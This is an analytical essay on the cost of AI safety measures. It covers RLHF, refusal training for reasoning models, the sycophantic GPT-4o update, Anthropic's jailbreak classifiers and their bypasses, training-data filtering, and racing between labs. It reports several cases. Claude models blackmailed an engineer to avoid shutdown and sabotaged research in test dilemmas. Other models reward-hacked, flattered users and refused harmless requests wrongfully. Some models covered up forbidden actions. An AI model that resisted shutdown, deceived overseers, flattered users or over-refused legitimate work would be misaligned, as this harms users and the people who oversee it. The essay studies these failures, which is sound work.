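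Their experiments also separated two goals that RLHF usually combines, helpfulness and harmlessness. For one dataset, people chose the more helpful of two answers. For the other, they tried to provoke the model and marked the more harmful answer. A reward model trained on only one dataset did much worse than chance on the other. Training on both worked well, especially for large models. Assistants trained only to be helpful were far easier to provoke into causing harm. Customers pay mainly for helpfulness, so the part of RLHF that enhances performance is largely separate from the part that protects other people, even though a single training run can do both.

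### Did RLHF speed up the race?

In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defends his work on RLHF at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020. He had long expected simple versions to run into trouble, because people can't always evaluate the consequences of what an AI system does. But more ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other, use many of the same components. He also thought researchers would learn more about the hard problems once they had basic solutions working.

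He also doubted that RLHF had made much commercial difference so far. He argued that imitating good answers worked nearly as well and that companies would have developed RLHF eventually. He guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by a few days. Holding the method back would also have had a downside, because people would have underestimated what models could do and then scaled them up more abruptly.

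The critics' main evidence was ChatGPT, which reached an estimated 100 million monthly users within about two months of its launch in November 2022. One commenter on *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* credited most of this success to RLHF and equated it with about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. Christiano gave more credit to the chat interface, easier access and better underlying models. But when the commenter put total AI investment at $200 billion to $500 billion, Christiano accepted that ChatGPT might have raised that total by 2 to 5%. He estimated that the release had brought advanced AI forward by one to four weeks.

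The critic also pointed to Sydney, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which became notorious in February 2023 for hostile replies. One outside observer guessed that Microsoft had trained it by imitation alone. If so, the next best method had produced a chatbot the company could hardly sell. This evidence is suggestive, but it depends on that guess.

If imitation worked nearly as well as RLHF, as Christiano's defence holds, then RLHF did little to speed up the AI race, but it is also a weaker example of performance-enhancing safety than its reputation suggests. If the critics are right, RLHF is a strong example, and its commercial value makes it dangerous. As in the model of Jensen and colleagues, the net effect on risk would depend on the sizes of the safety and performance gains, and nobody in the dispute had measured either.

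Another objection was that RLHF hides problems, because it trains models to avoid behavior that looks bad but not behavior that is bad and looks fine. Christiano replied that researchers could still study models trained without RLHF, and that without it, companies would have hidden the same problems with cruder fixes.

### The case for a negative alignment tax

AE Studio, a company that does alignment research, treats RLHF as an early sign that the alignment tax can be negative. It argues that companies will build more capable AI whatever safety researchers do, so researchers should look for techniques that companies can't do without. GPT-4 was safer and far more useful after its alignment training than before, and the leading developers all adopted RLHF because they needed it to compete. AE Studio accepts that RLHF probably won't work for much stronger systems, and hopes to find better techniques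 with the same commercial appeal.

It compares alignment to solar power, which was once an expensive luxury but is now cheaper than fossil fuel in many regions. The comparison suits some techniques better than others. A solar farm can cost less than the power station it replaces, but a filter is added to a model, so at best it adds nothing to the model's cost.

Several commenters thought the argument combined two separate effects of training. Training teaches a model to answer questions, which makes it more useful and arguably more dangerous. It also teaches the model to refuse some requests, which makes it safer and slightly less useful. On this view, the refusals still carry a positive tax, but the gains from the rest of the training offset it.

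One commenter described an AI agent that predicts the consequences of an action before taking it. These predictions could make the agent more capable, but checking whether an action is both ethical and effective takes slightly longer than checking only whether it is effective. This is true even if the ethical check takes almost no extra effort to develop.

Another reply argued that alignment work can make AI more useful on average even if a safe transformative AI, one powerful enough to reshape society, is harder to build than a dangerous one. AE Studio agreed. A company could therefore adopt every safety technique that improves its product and still find that the safe version of its most powerful system is harder to build.

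### Safety training for reasoning models

Anthropic's 2022 results suggested that the tax would disappear as models grew. Research on reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, has made that less certain. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained an openly available reasoning model, s1.1-32B, on 1,000 examples of refusing harmful requests. They tried two datasets: SafeChain, in which a long chain of thought precedes each refusal, and DirectRefusal, in which a short, fixed one does. In both cases the model learned by imitating examples, without a reward model, so the results concern safety training in general more than RLHF.

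| Stage of training | Average score on three reasoning tests | Harmful answers to harmful questions |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After further training on SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| After further training on DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |

Training on DirectRefusal took ten minutes on eight chips, so it cost almost nothing. But afterwards the model reasoned worse than it had before its reasoning training.

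Part of this loss seems to arise because other models or people usually write the training examples. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) had a smaller reasoning model put the examples into its own words before training. Training on the original DirectRefusal examples cut the model's average reasoning score from 57.8% to 18.5%, while training on the reworded ones cut it only to 48.7%. The average safety score was 96.3% with the reworded examples, slightly below the 99.5% with the originals. Rewording is almost purely progress of the "cheaper" kind, since it reaches nearly the same safety with much less lost performance.

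In the more recent *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) calculate two adjustments at each training step, one that would improve safety and another that would improve reasoning. If the two conflict, they remove the part of the safety adjustment that works against reasoning. For example, if reasoning improves as the second coordinate increases, a safety adjustment of (3, −1) becomes (3, 0). In a model with 7 billion parameters, the average safety score rose from 44.0% to 92.8%, while the average for mathematics, coding and knowledge fell only from 65.5% to 64.8%. They also trained a 671-billion-parameter model, which lost 1.3 points on a knowledge test.

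Sun and colleagues say that this effectively eliminates the safety tax, but they define the tax as lost reasoning ability. Before safety training, the 7-billion-parameter model wrongly refused 4.7% of harmless requests in tests designed to provoke such mistakes. The version whose safety scores match the headline results refused 47.7%. Extra training on harmless requests reduced this to 22.3% but made the model slightly less safe. Ordinary users would see fewer refusals, because they ask fewer borderline questions than these tests contain. Still, much of the tax now takes the form of wrongful refusals, which the definition doesn't count.

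*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) likewise concludes that earlier remedies reduced the tax but left a slight loss. However, *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) compared 32 models and found that the three safest were all reasoning models. Two of the three came from OpenAI, though, so the developer's safety training may explain the result just as well as reasoning does.

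### When people prefer the worse answer

Refusals annoy users, but users can also reward behaviour that harms them. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered people, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. It began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) partly attributes this behaviour to a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, the new signal had probably weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

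OpenAI's tests before the release had looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no flattery test in its release process and released the update based on the users' response. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* reports that Ryan Lowe, who had helped lead the InstructGPT project, responded that including thumbs-up data at all was risky.

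Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain how a mild preference for agreement can grow during training. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the model initially agrees with it in a share p of its answers. If agreeing answers all score d points more than answers that correct the user, idealised RLHF changes the share to

pe^(βd)/(1 − p + pe^(βd))

where β measures how hard the training pushes towards high scores. With p at 20% and d at 1, the share rises to 40% when β is 1 and to 65% when β is 2. If corrections score one point more instead, it falls to 8% when β is 1. A model that never agrees with the false belief to begin with does not start doing so.

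Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreeing with a user's mistake. For each prompt containing a mistake, they generated 64 answers that agreed with it and 64 that corrected it. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers made agreement more common on those prompts and rarer on the rest. Preference training can therefore reduce agreement with users' mistakes on most questions while increasing it on a large minority.

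Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the score of any answer that agrees with a false belief. In the example, a penalty of one point would return agreement to 20%. They proved that this method changes the trained model as little as possible while stopping agreement from increasing. They have not tested the method, and it needs a reliable way to detect agreement during training.

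Flattery is one kind of reward hacking, and Bai and colleagues saw signs of reward hacking in 2022. They split their preference data in half, trained a reward model on each half, and used only the first model to train an assistant. The two models gave the assistant similar scores until it had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the first gave it higher scores than the second, which suggests that the assistant was learning the first model's quirks. Sun and colleagues try to limit reward hacking by scoring four aspects of each answer separately, including whether the reasoning and the final answer are consistent.

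### Failures that raters cannot see

The same formula applies to failures that nobody notices. Suppose a model sometimes writes a program with a hidden security flaw, and raters can't tell it from a sound one. Both programs get the same score, so d is zero and training doesn't change how common the flaw is. If the flawed program looks more polished, training makes the flaw more common. RLHF therefore links safety to usefulness most reliably where people can recognise a failure and dislike it, as with rude or obviously false answers.

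Rare failures are also hard to train away. InstructGPT's rankings covered 33,000 prompts with at most nine answers each, so a failure that occurs in one answer in a million had at most about a one in four chance of appearing in them. Christiano wants further RLHF research to focus on rare, high-stakes failures, on tasks that people struggle to judge, and on cases where a model seems to have information it does not give its users.

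Training on visible failures might still help with hidden ones if good behaviour generalises. InstructGPT learned to follow instructions in French and answer questions about code, although its preference training contained very little of either. Behaving well when nobody can check is a very different and harder kind of generalisation, which Anthropic studied in 2026.

Misuse weakens the link for a different reason. A rater can easily see that an answer explains how to make a weapon, but the person who asked wanted that answer. Other customers gain almost nothing when the model refuses, and they lose a little whenever it mistakes one of their questions for a dangerous one.

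## Misuse filters and removal of dangerous training data

A developer can fight misuse by screening a model's conversations or by keeping dangerous material out of its training data. Most customers wouldn't pay for either, so adoption depends heavily on what each costs. Anthropic has published enough to show how the cost of screening changed between 2025 and 2026.

### How the classifiers work

Anthropic's researchers start with a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language about what users may and may not get. In the chemical weapons example from *Constitutional Classifiers*, the model may explain high-school chemistry but may not help anyone buy or purify restricted chemicals. A language model that hasn't been trained to refuse requests then writes examples of allowed and forbidden questions and answers. The researchers reword and translate these examples, then train smaller language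 models to tell the allowed ones from the forbidden ones.

The input classifier checks a user's question. The output classifier checks the answer while the model is writing it. After each word or part of a word, it estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and the answer stops if the estimate passes a threshold. Users can therefore read an answer as it appears instead of waiting for a check of the finished text.

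Lowering a filter's threshold blocks more dangerous answers but also more harmless ones, so blocking more does not by itself make a filter better. A filter is better if it blocks more dangerous answers without blocking more harmless ones, or if it blocks fewer harmless answers while still catching as many dangerous ones.

Misuse classifiers mainly target universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that draw detailed answers to nearly every question in a dangerous field. A person without scientific training would need reliable help with many steps to make a weapon. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 protections*, which describes how the company uses the classifiers in its products, explains that they are not meant to stop people from looking up single, widely available facts.

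### What became stronger and what became cheaper

In automated tests, a model with the 2025 classifiers refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the same model without them. This refusal rate doesn't measure the chance of preventing harm, because people can make many attempts. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, someone who made 50 attempts would have a 92% chance of getting at least one answer, though one answer would rarely be enough to cause harm.

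Anthropic also offered 405 people up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Nobody found one in more than 3,000 hours of attempts. However, the participants tested a prototype that refused far more harmless requests than the later version did. The later version's 95% refusal rate comes only from automated tests.

Cunningham and colleagues then changed the design in three steps. They began with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the question, because some answers seem harmless on their own. This classifier needed about 50% more computing power than the 2025 design.

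In the next step, a smaller classifier reads every conversation first and passes about a tenth of them to the large one. Many false alarms are acceptable at this stage because a flagged conversation is only sent to the large classifier for another check.

The last step added probes, simple formulas that check the guarded model's internal calculations for signs of harmful content. The model already does those calculations to produce its answer, so running a probe adds almost no computation.

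The table compares the four designs. A method counts as a serious weakness if it got more than five of the eight target questions answered, each in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Design | Computing power (2025 design = 1) | Serious weaknesses per million test queries | Change from the design above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 classifiers | 1 | 18.7 | – |
| Exchange classifier | 1.5 | 8.8 | Stronger but more expensive |
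| Small classifier first | 0.28 | 8.8 | Cheaper |
| Probes added | Under 0.04 | Lowest of the four | Cheaper and stronger |

If these ratios also hold for the 23.7% that the 2025 classifiers added to the cost of running the model, the final design adds a little under 1%. Mistaken refusals also fell, from 0.38% to 0.05% of ordinary conversations.

The evidence for the savings is better than the evidence for the added strength. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 queries to the 2025 design and two in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier. If both designs were equally strong, testers would still have about a one in four chance of finding two or fewer in the second test. Outside the paid testing programme, experts also found universal jailbreaks for the design with the small classifier in front, although this took substantial effort and automated tools. That design is therefore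 less robust than the results from paid testers alone suggest.

Ordinary progress in AI can also make safety cheaper. Part of the saving came from a newer underlying model and more efficient software, which cut the cost of the large classifier to a third before any saving from the small one.

### Who bears the cost of mistakes

A filter can have a low overall refusal rate and still block a large share of a small group's conversations. For example, if one conversation in a thousand is about professional virology, and a filter blocks half of these and nothing else, the overall refusal rate is only 0.05%.

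Anthropic's Fable 5 shows that misuse filters can reduce a model's usefulness more in some areas than in others. When the company released the model in June 2026, it deliberately blocked almost all biology questions and sent them to a less capable model, so users got weaker answers. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed general access by weeks or months. The filters also interfered with outside testing. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their prompts or passed them to the weaker model. On the ProgramBench benchmark, the fallback rate was 100%.

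In July, Anthropic added a classifier that blocked a newly reported jailbreak in more than 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding, as Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. The company may simply have accepted more false positives to block more misuse, without making the filters better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

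In August, Anthropic rewrote the biology rules with expert advice and retrained the classifier. About 85% fewer biology questions then fell back to the weaker model. This looks like the "cheaper" kind of progress, provided that protection stayed the same. Anthropic checked that the new classifier would still generally block harmful research and dual-use research, which could serve either medicine or weapons, but that check is less exact than a protection rate.

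The filters still limit the people who might gain most from the model. Fable 5 sends questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, so Anthropic does not consider it usable for professional biology research or drug development. The company's remedy is to give verified researchers access with looser filters. If that works, it will reduce the burden on them without making the classifier more accurate.

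### Leaving dangerous material out of training

Misuse filters offer little protection for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The filter is a classifier separate from the model, so users who run the model on their own computers can leave it out. Training-data filtering builds the protection into the model itself, because the developer removes dangerous material from the training text and then trains the model as usual.

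Kyle O'Brien and colleagues tested this approach in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained language models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without text that could help someone make biological weapons. Their filter resembles Anthropic's two-stage design. A keyword search picks out suspect documents, and a classifier then decides which to remove. Filtering took little computing power compared with training.

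The filtered models had much less dangerous knowledge but did about as well as unfiltered models on unrelated tests. They were also hard to retrain on the missing material, whereas a little further training can undo most safety measures that developers add later. For open-weight models this is probably an effectiveness gain, since spending more on a filter that users can remove would not give the same protection. However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information if they were given it, for instance through a search tool.

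A developer pays for data filtering once, while a classifier adds to the cost of every conversation. But mistakes in data filtering are harder to correct. Anthropic retrained its biology classifier in several weeks, whereas a developer that removed too much from the pretraining data might have to train the model again. That developer also could not restore the missing knowledge for a verified vaccine researcher by switching off a filter. Fable 5 and the restricted model Mythos 5 can share one underlying model because the safeguards that distinguish them are outside that model.

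### Is lost hacking ability a cost?

The Chinese company Moonshot used a similar approach for Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model it announced in October 2026. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that removing material about cyberattacks from the training data lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had scored 33%.

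K3.1 Pro appears to build on the same pretrained model as K3 and to differ mainly in its later training, as Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Moonshot therefore probably removed the material from the later training data, so the model may retain any hacking knowledge K3 acquired in pretraining. K3.1 Pro is thus a weaker test of data filtering than *Deep Ignorance*, which filtered the data before training began.

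The measure was meant to take ability away from criminals, so the loss of 9.5 points was a drawback only to the extent that it also took away something honest customers wanted. Security teams, for example, write working exploits to prove that a flaw is real before they fix it. Their loss cannot be distinguished from the criminals' loss using a single hacking score.

A better way to measure whether the removal weakened useful abilities would be to compare the two versions of K3.1 Pro on tasks Moonshot wanted the model to keep doing well, such as ordinary programming and repairing security flaws. If the scores stayed the same, customers lost little. Comparing K3.1 Pro with other companies' models would be less informative, because Ren and colleagues found that models with less dangerous knowledge are usually less capable overall.

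Removing the dangerous data doesn't seem to have ruined the product. According to Constantin, Moonshot says K3.1 Pro rivals the top US models on coding. But Maier points out that nobody outside the company could check its results before it published the weights, which it promised to do by 4 November.

Moonshot's removal of dangerous training data prevented only about a sixth of the new model's improvement in hacking. The model scored 48 points higher than its predecessor, and would have scored 57.5 points higher without the removal. Publishing the weights lets anyone download a model that scores well over twice as high on this test as its predecessor.

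The removal reduced risk if Moonshot would have published the weights anyway, because it made the published model less dangerous. If Moonshot would otherwise have kept the 90.5% version private, the removal helped put a much better hacking tool into general circulation. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) links the decision to growing fears about AI-assisted attacks, but those fears are consistent with either choice.

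### Waiting for a better filter

Anthropic has been more explicit about the connection between safeguards and release. On 30 November 2026, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. He wrote that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The pause is separate from the company's delay in training its next model and was apparently still in force in early December.

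Here a better filter leads directly to more deployment. The same thing had happened earlier in the year, when Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from general release, then launched Fable 5 after months of work on safeguards it considered "robust enough for a general release". Similarly, in the model of a lone developer, a higher safety ceiling could persuade a cautious lab to deploy.

Improving a misuse filter can increase or decrease misuse, as an invented example shows. Suppose that people would make 10,000 serious attempts to misuse a model each month, and that its developer will release it only if no more than 50 would succeed. With a filter that stops 99% of attempts, 100 would succeed, so the developer doesn't release the model and the public cannot misuse it. If the filter improves to 99.5%, the developer releases the model and 50 attempts succeed each month. For a developer that had already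 released the model with the 99% filter, the same improvement would reduce successful attempts from 100 a month to 50.

As with flying, total harm can rise even as the risk per use falls, if use grows enough. But the release also benefits honest users, including people who defend computers and develop medicines.

The example also suggests why a filter that is adequate for one model may not be for the next. If each successful misuse of the new model would do twice as much harm, the filter's failure rate must halve, from 0.5% to 0.25%, to keep the expected harm the same. Expected harm can therefore rise even while filters steadily improve.

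It is less clear which kind of progress would end the pause. Fable 5's launch shows that Anthropic could release a model with an imprecise filter by blocking nearly everything in a dangerous field. If the obstacle now is that such a broad filter would make a new model too annoying to sell, reducing mistaken refusals would be enough. If jailbreaks would get through however broad the filter was, Anthropic needs more effective safeguards. Amodei's reference to a standard suggests that the problem is inadequate protection, but a standard could also cover mistaken refusals.

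*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares jumped after the announcement. This is weak evidence that investors reward caution, since the same essay contained several other announcements and share prices move for many reasons.

For companies that would release their models anyway, better filters simply reduce misuse. Amodei argues that other developers can adopt safety methods once someone publishes them. A rival would be more likely to add an accurate classifier if it were cheap. This does not help with models whose weights are already public, because their users can run them without the classifier.

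## Raising the safety ceiling when alignment is hard

Misuse filters guard against dangerous requests but do much less about a model that pursues goals its makers did not intend. Nobody knows how far present methods can go towards preventing that, and in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) bases his view of the company on this uncertainty. He thinks Anthropic looks great if the problems are difficult but within reach of its approaches, and that things look grim for everyone if they are well beyond them.

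The same uncertainty affects which safety research is most valuable. Let q be the chance that present methods, applied in full, would make a highly capable system safe, and let a be the chance that every developer of such a system applies them in full. If the methods work either for every developer or for none, the chance that all the systems are safe is qa. Cheaper methods raise a, and more effective methods raise q.

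Suppose a is 0.5. If q is 0.9, adding 0.1 to a raises the probability of safety by nine percentage points, while adding 0.1 to q raises it by five. If q is 0.1, the same additions raise it by one point and five points, respectively. If q is zero, reducing the method's cost can spread its use but does not make safety more likely, because the method does not work.

This calculation leaves out how hard each improvement is to achieve, and cheap methods may well be easier to find. But developers already have a commercial reason to cut the cost of methods they use. They have less reason to pay for general methods that would help their rivals just as much, so outside funders may add more by supporting those.

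A further-reaching method also doesn't have to be cheap at first. Anthropic's misuse classifiers became stronger and more expensive before they became cheap. Even a method that stayed expensive could be very useful if developers used it only for the most dangerous tasks, as *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated* proposes.

### A tax that changes with capability

Present safety methods may work well enough at one level of capability but fail completely at another. *Safety tax functions* measures the safety tax as safety investment divided by capability investment, and plots how the tax required changes as a technology grows more powerful. Some safety problems have lasting solutions, such as fire-resistant materials for buildings. Others, like computer security, need continuing work because each advance creates new ways to attack.

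Most technologies probably combine the two, with a peak while researchers are still learning how to make the technology safe and a lower long-run level afterwards. Cotton-Barratt thinks the height of the peak matters most. Coordination would be fairly easy if developers never had to spend more than a thousandth as much on safety as on capability, but extremely hard if they had to spend a thousand times as much. A sudden peak is also harder to meet than a gradual one.

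Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *AI safety tax dynamics*, expects the peak to come when AI is mildly to moderately superintelligent, meaning somewhat better than people at research and strategic planning. Systems about as smart as people would struggle to cause an existential catastrophe, because they would find it hard to build their own power base or run a secret laboratory with enough computing power to compete. A system could try to steer a leading lab from within, but the lab would have far more hard power and could look for signs of this.

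He expects the tax to fall again by the time AI is strongly superintelligent. By then, researchers, many of them AI systems, should have a general theory of alignment and much practice applying it. They might also have learned to build minds that think safely by design and need little supervision.

In the dangerous middle period, AI may automate capability research much faster than safety research. Capability is easier to score, so researchers can train AI systems to improve it. Safety work may also require judgement about questions that nobody can yet test. A commenter, Will Aldred, put the chance that superintelligence would be philosophically competent by default at 30 to 40%. Cotton-Barratt replied that alignment needs just a weaker form of this competence, the ability to reason well about factual questions that experiments can't answer. If even that skill arrives late, the tax may stay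 high for longer than he expects.

Suppose the required tax is 5% for early AGI, 300% at the peak and 10% in the long run, and competition prevents developers from paying more than 20% (all figures are invented). Halving the cost of every safety method lowers the peak only to 150%, which developers still can't pay. They need either a much better method or an agreement that lets them all pay more. Cotton-Barratt recommends preparing for such an agreement and speeding up uses of AI that would help with coordination and safety research. He would continue safety work on early AGI, because that risk comes first and can't be dealt with later. He says he is not very confident in any of this.

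### When safety is all or nothing

Partial progress can do harm if a powerful system can only be safe or catastrophic. A household robot that sometimes injured people would not sell. Research that stopped the injuries would make the robot profitable and encourage its maker to build more powerful versions. If the safety method then failed abruptly at some level of capability, the maker would have had no warning from smaller accidents.

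For example, suppose a powerful system has a 5% chance of being safe, and there is a 60% chance that accidents with weaker systems lead its developer to cancel it. The chance of catastrophe is 40% of 95%, or 38%. Now suppose safety research doubles the chance that the system is safe to 10%, but also prevents the early accidents, so the developer always deploys. The chance of catastrophe rises to 90%. To avoid increasing the risk, the research would have to make the system at least 62% likely to be safe.

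One reply is that the developer might have deployed anyway, in which case the research lowers the risk from 95% to 90%. Another is that failures may vary in severity, so a system whose goals are closer to what people want might do less damage, even if those goals are not quite right. *Safety tax functions* treats safety as a matter of degree, with each extra investment lowering the remaining risk.

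Partial progress can also reveal how large the risk is. If the research in the example also produced a test that caught three quarters of unsafe systems before release, the chance of catastrophe would be 22.5%, below the original 38%. The research would break even if the test caught about 58% of unsafe systems. Both figures assume that the developer acts on the result. It may also be worth continuing safety research while its value is in doubt, because a research programme is easier to stop than to start.

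Research can reveal the danger or hide it, depending on how developers use their tests. If a developer trains a model to pass a test, the model may pass while still having the problem the test was meant to detect.

### How far present training reaches

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Teaching Claude Why*, using fictional dilemmas in which earlier Claude models had behaved badly. In one, a model learned that a company was about to shut it down, and could blackmail the engineer responsible. In others, it could sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of further training, then measured how often it took the unethical option across the three tests. The model could not have recognised the scenarios from its original training, which predated their publication.

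| Further training | Amount of text, in tokens (words or parts of words) | Unethical choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar examples that explain the ethical reasons | About 30 million | 3% |
| More examples of that kind | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face their own ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

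The advice data looked much less like the test, because the user faced the dilemma and the model only discussed it. Yet it matched the best result with about 1/28 as much text. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. Claude had rewritten each one to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without this rewriting, the model still made unethical choices 19% of the time.

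The researchers also ran a separate automated audit covering a wider range of misbehaviour. Training on dilemmas like those in the original test did not reduce misbehaviour in the audit, and the model trained on advice did best overall. On the original test, the advice data made training cheaper, since it reached the same score with less text. The audit suggests that the advice data was also more effective, because training on test-like dilemmas did not catch up even when that data was nearly tripled. The audit doesn't establish either method's ceiling.

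Anthropic's released models fit the same pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on the test-like dilemmas and almost never chose blackmail, but in very different situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on the dilemmas. The two models differ in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment.

Another method changes the text a model is trained on before it learns to be an assistant. Kutasov and colleagues trained a base model on documents about Claude's constitution and stories of AI systems behaving well, then on a small set of ordinary conversations. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, though the stories were not about blackmail. In another experiment, the benefit of the constitutional documents lasted through reinforcement learning. But that reinforcement learning was meant to make the model harmless, so the experiment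 doesn't show whether the benefit would last through long training on goals that reward cheating. The researchers say their methods would not by themselves prevent a model from learning to cheat in such training.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) give more reason for optimism in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents devise training methods to reduce ten known failures, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in audits with long conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. These methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

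These ten failures already had public benchmarks, so an agent could tell whether its method was working. The peak Cotton-Barratt fears would come partly from problems without such benchmarks. Anthropic's *automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* adds that the audits only approximate real misbehaviour and nobody tested whether the gains last through extensive training on other tasks.

Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies models' internal workings, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" (*Interpretability team priorities update*, 2026). Lindsey reported that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the earlier experiments, in which a few carefully made datasets carried over well and the obvious one did not. Lindsey's post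 sets out research priorities and doesn't report a new experiment, but it draws on the team's investigations of real failures, in which Claude and other systems aimed cyberattacks at real people and computers and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take.

evhub (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a post adapted from a document for Anthropic staff, judged most current language models to be pretty well aligned but remained very worried about later ones. Both judgements can be right if the ceiling falls as capability rises. It may also become harder to see where the ceiling is, since the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

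The evidence therefore supports putting considerable effort into methods that could work on far more capable systems. Current training clearly improves current models, and some of it generalizes far beyond the cases it covers. But no study has shown that doing more of it would make a superintelligent system safe, and Kutasov and colleagues say that aligning such systems is still unsolved.

### Research that makes restraint pay

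Raising the ceiling could also change how rivals behave. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms each choose how fast to advance, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed), while research raises the safety threshold at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. A disaster can strike only while the leader is above the threshold, and it permanently ends both firms' profits.

A firm's profit grows by α for each unit of its own capability and shrinks by β for each unit of its rival's. If both firms advance together, each firm's profit grows by α − β per unit. The model treats development as free, so the only cost of restraint is lost profit growth.

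In the simplest version, the hazard, which is the rate at which disasters strike, is a constant λ anywhere above the threshold. Suppose the firms start level with each other and exactly on the threshold. If r is the rate at which they discount future profit, the value of each strategy, as a multiple of a firm's current yearly profit, is

joint pacing (both firms advance with the threshold): 1/(r − g(α − β))

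joint racing (both firms go at full speed): 1/(r + λ − (α − β))

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when λ is at least (1 − g)(α − β), the growth the firms give up by pacing. If α − β is 0.10, this cutoff falls from 0.05 to 0.02 as g rises from 0.5 to 0.8. With the same α − β, if r is 0.20 and λ is 0.04 (roughly a 4% chance of disaster a year), racing is worth 7.1 years of current profit for both values of g. Pacing is worth 6.7 years when g is 0.5 and 8.3 years when g is 0.8.

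However, the firms may still race when both would prefer to pace. A firm that slows down together with its rival gives up growth of (1 − g)(α − β), because the rival's slower progress protects part of its profit. A firm that slows down alone gives up more, (1 − g)α, so racing remains an equilibrium until the hazard exceeds that amount. The next table uses α = 0.30 and β = 0.20.

| Safety speed, g | Lowest hazard at which pacing can last | Highest hazard at which racing can last | Equilibria when the hazard is 0.04 |
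|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.15 | Racing |
| 0.8 | 0.02 | 0.06 | Racing and pacing |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.03 | Pacing |

Fudenberg and Koh give an example of a firm with a small lead whose rival always races. If the leader paces until the rival catches up and then races, it earns about 1.5% less than if it races from the start. The loss is small, but it still makes slowing down alone a mistake.

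Fast safety progress eliminates racing in the table because the hazard jumps to its full level as soon as a firm crosses the threshold. If the hazard instead rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing can survive even when g is almost 1. Racing firms then move past the threshold so slowly that they face little danger for a long time. The extra profit from racing also shrinks, but no faster than the danger.

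Calculating this limit from their formulas with the same α, β and r shows that racing always remains an equilibrium if each unit of capability above the threshold adds no more than 0.03 to the yearly hazard. If each unit adds 0.02, two firms that race for ten years have a 39% chance of disaster when g is 0.5 and an 18% chance when g is 0.8, so safety research makes this race less dangerous but doesn't end it.

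Restraint also depends on where the firms start. If their systems are already far above the threshold, waiting for safety to catch up means a long pause during which the danger continues. The leader may then do better by racing forever, even if the rival would pace with it after catching up. Research that raises the threshold is therefore more valuable before the firms' systems are far above it.

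Firms must also be able to see each other's progress soon enough. In a version where capability stays hidden until deployment, a longer delay lets a firm build a bigger secret lead. With g at 0.8 and the other numbers from the table, pacing can last with a delay of up to about 5.4 years. If the hazard is 0.025 instead of 0.04, the limit falls to 1.1 years.

Automation could undo some of the benefit of safety research. If AI doubles the firms' top speed but safety still advances at 0.8 on the old scale, then by the same reasoning the hazard needed to make pacing worthwhile rises sixfold, from 0.02 to 0.12. Restraint would then be hardest in the period when Cotton-Barratt expects the safety tax to peak.

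### Why firms don't cancel the safety gain

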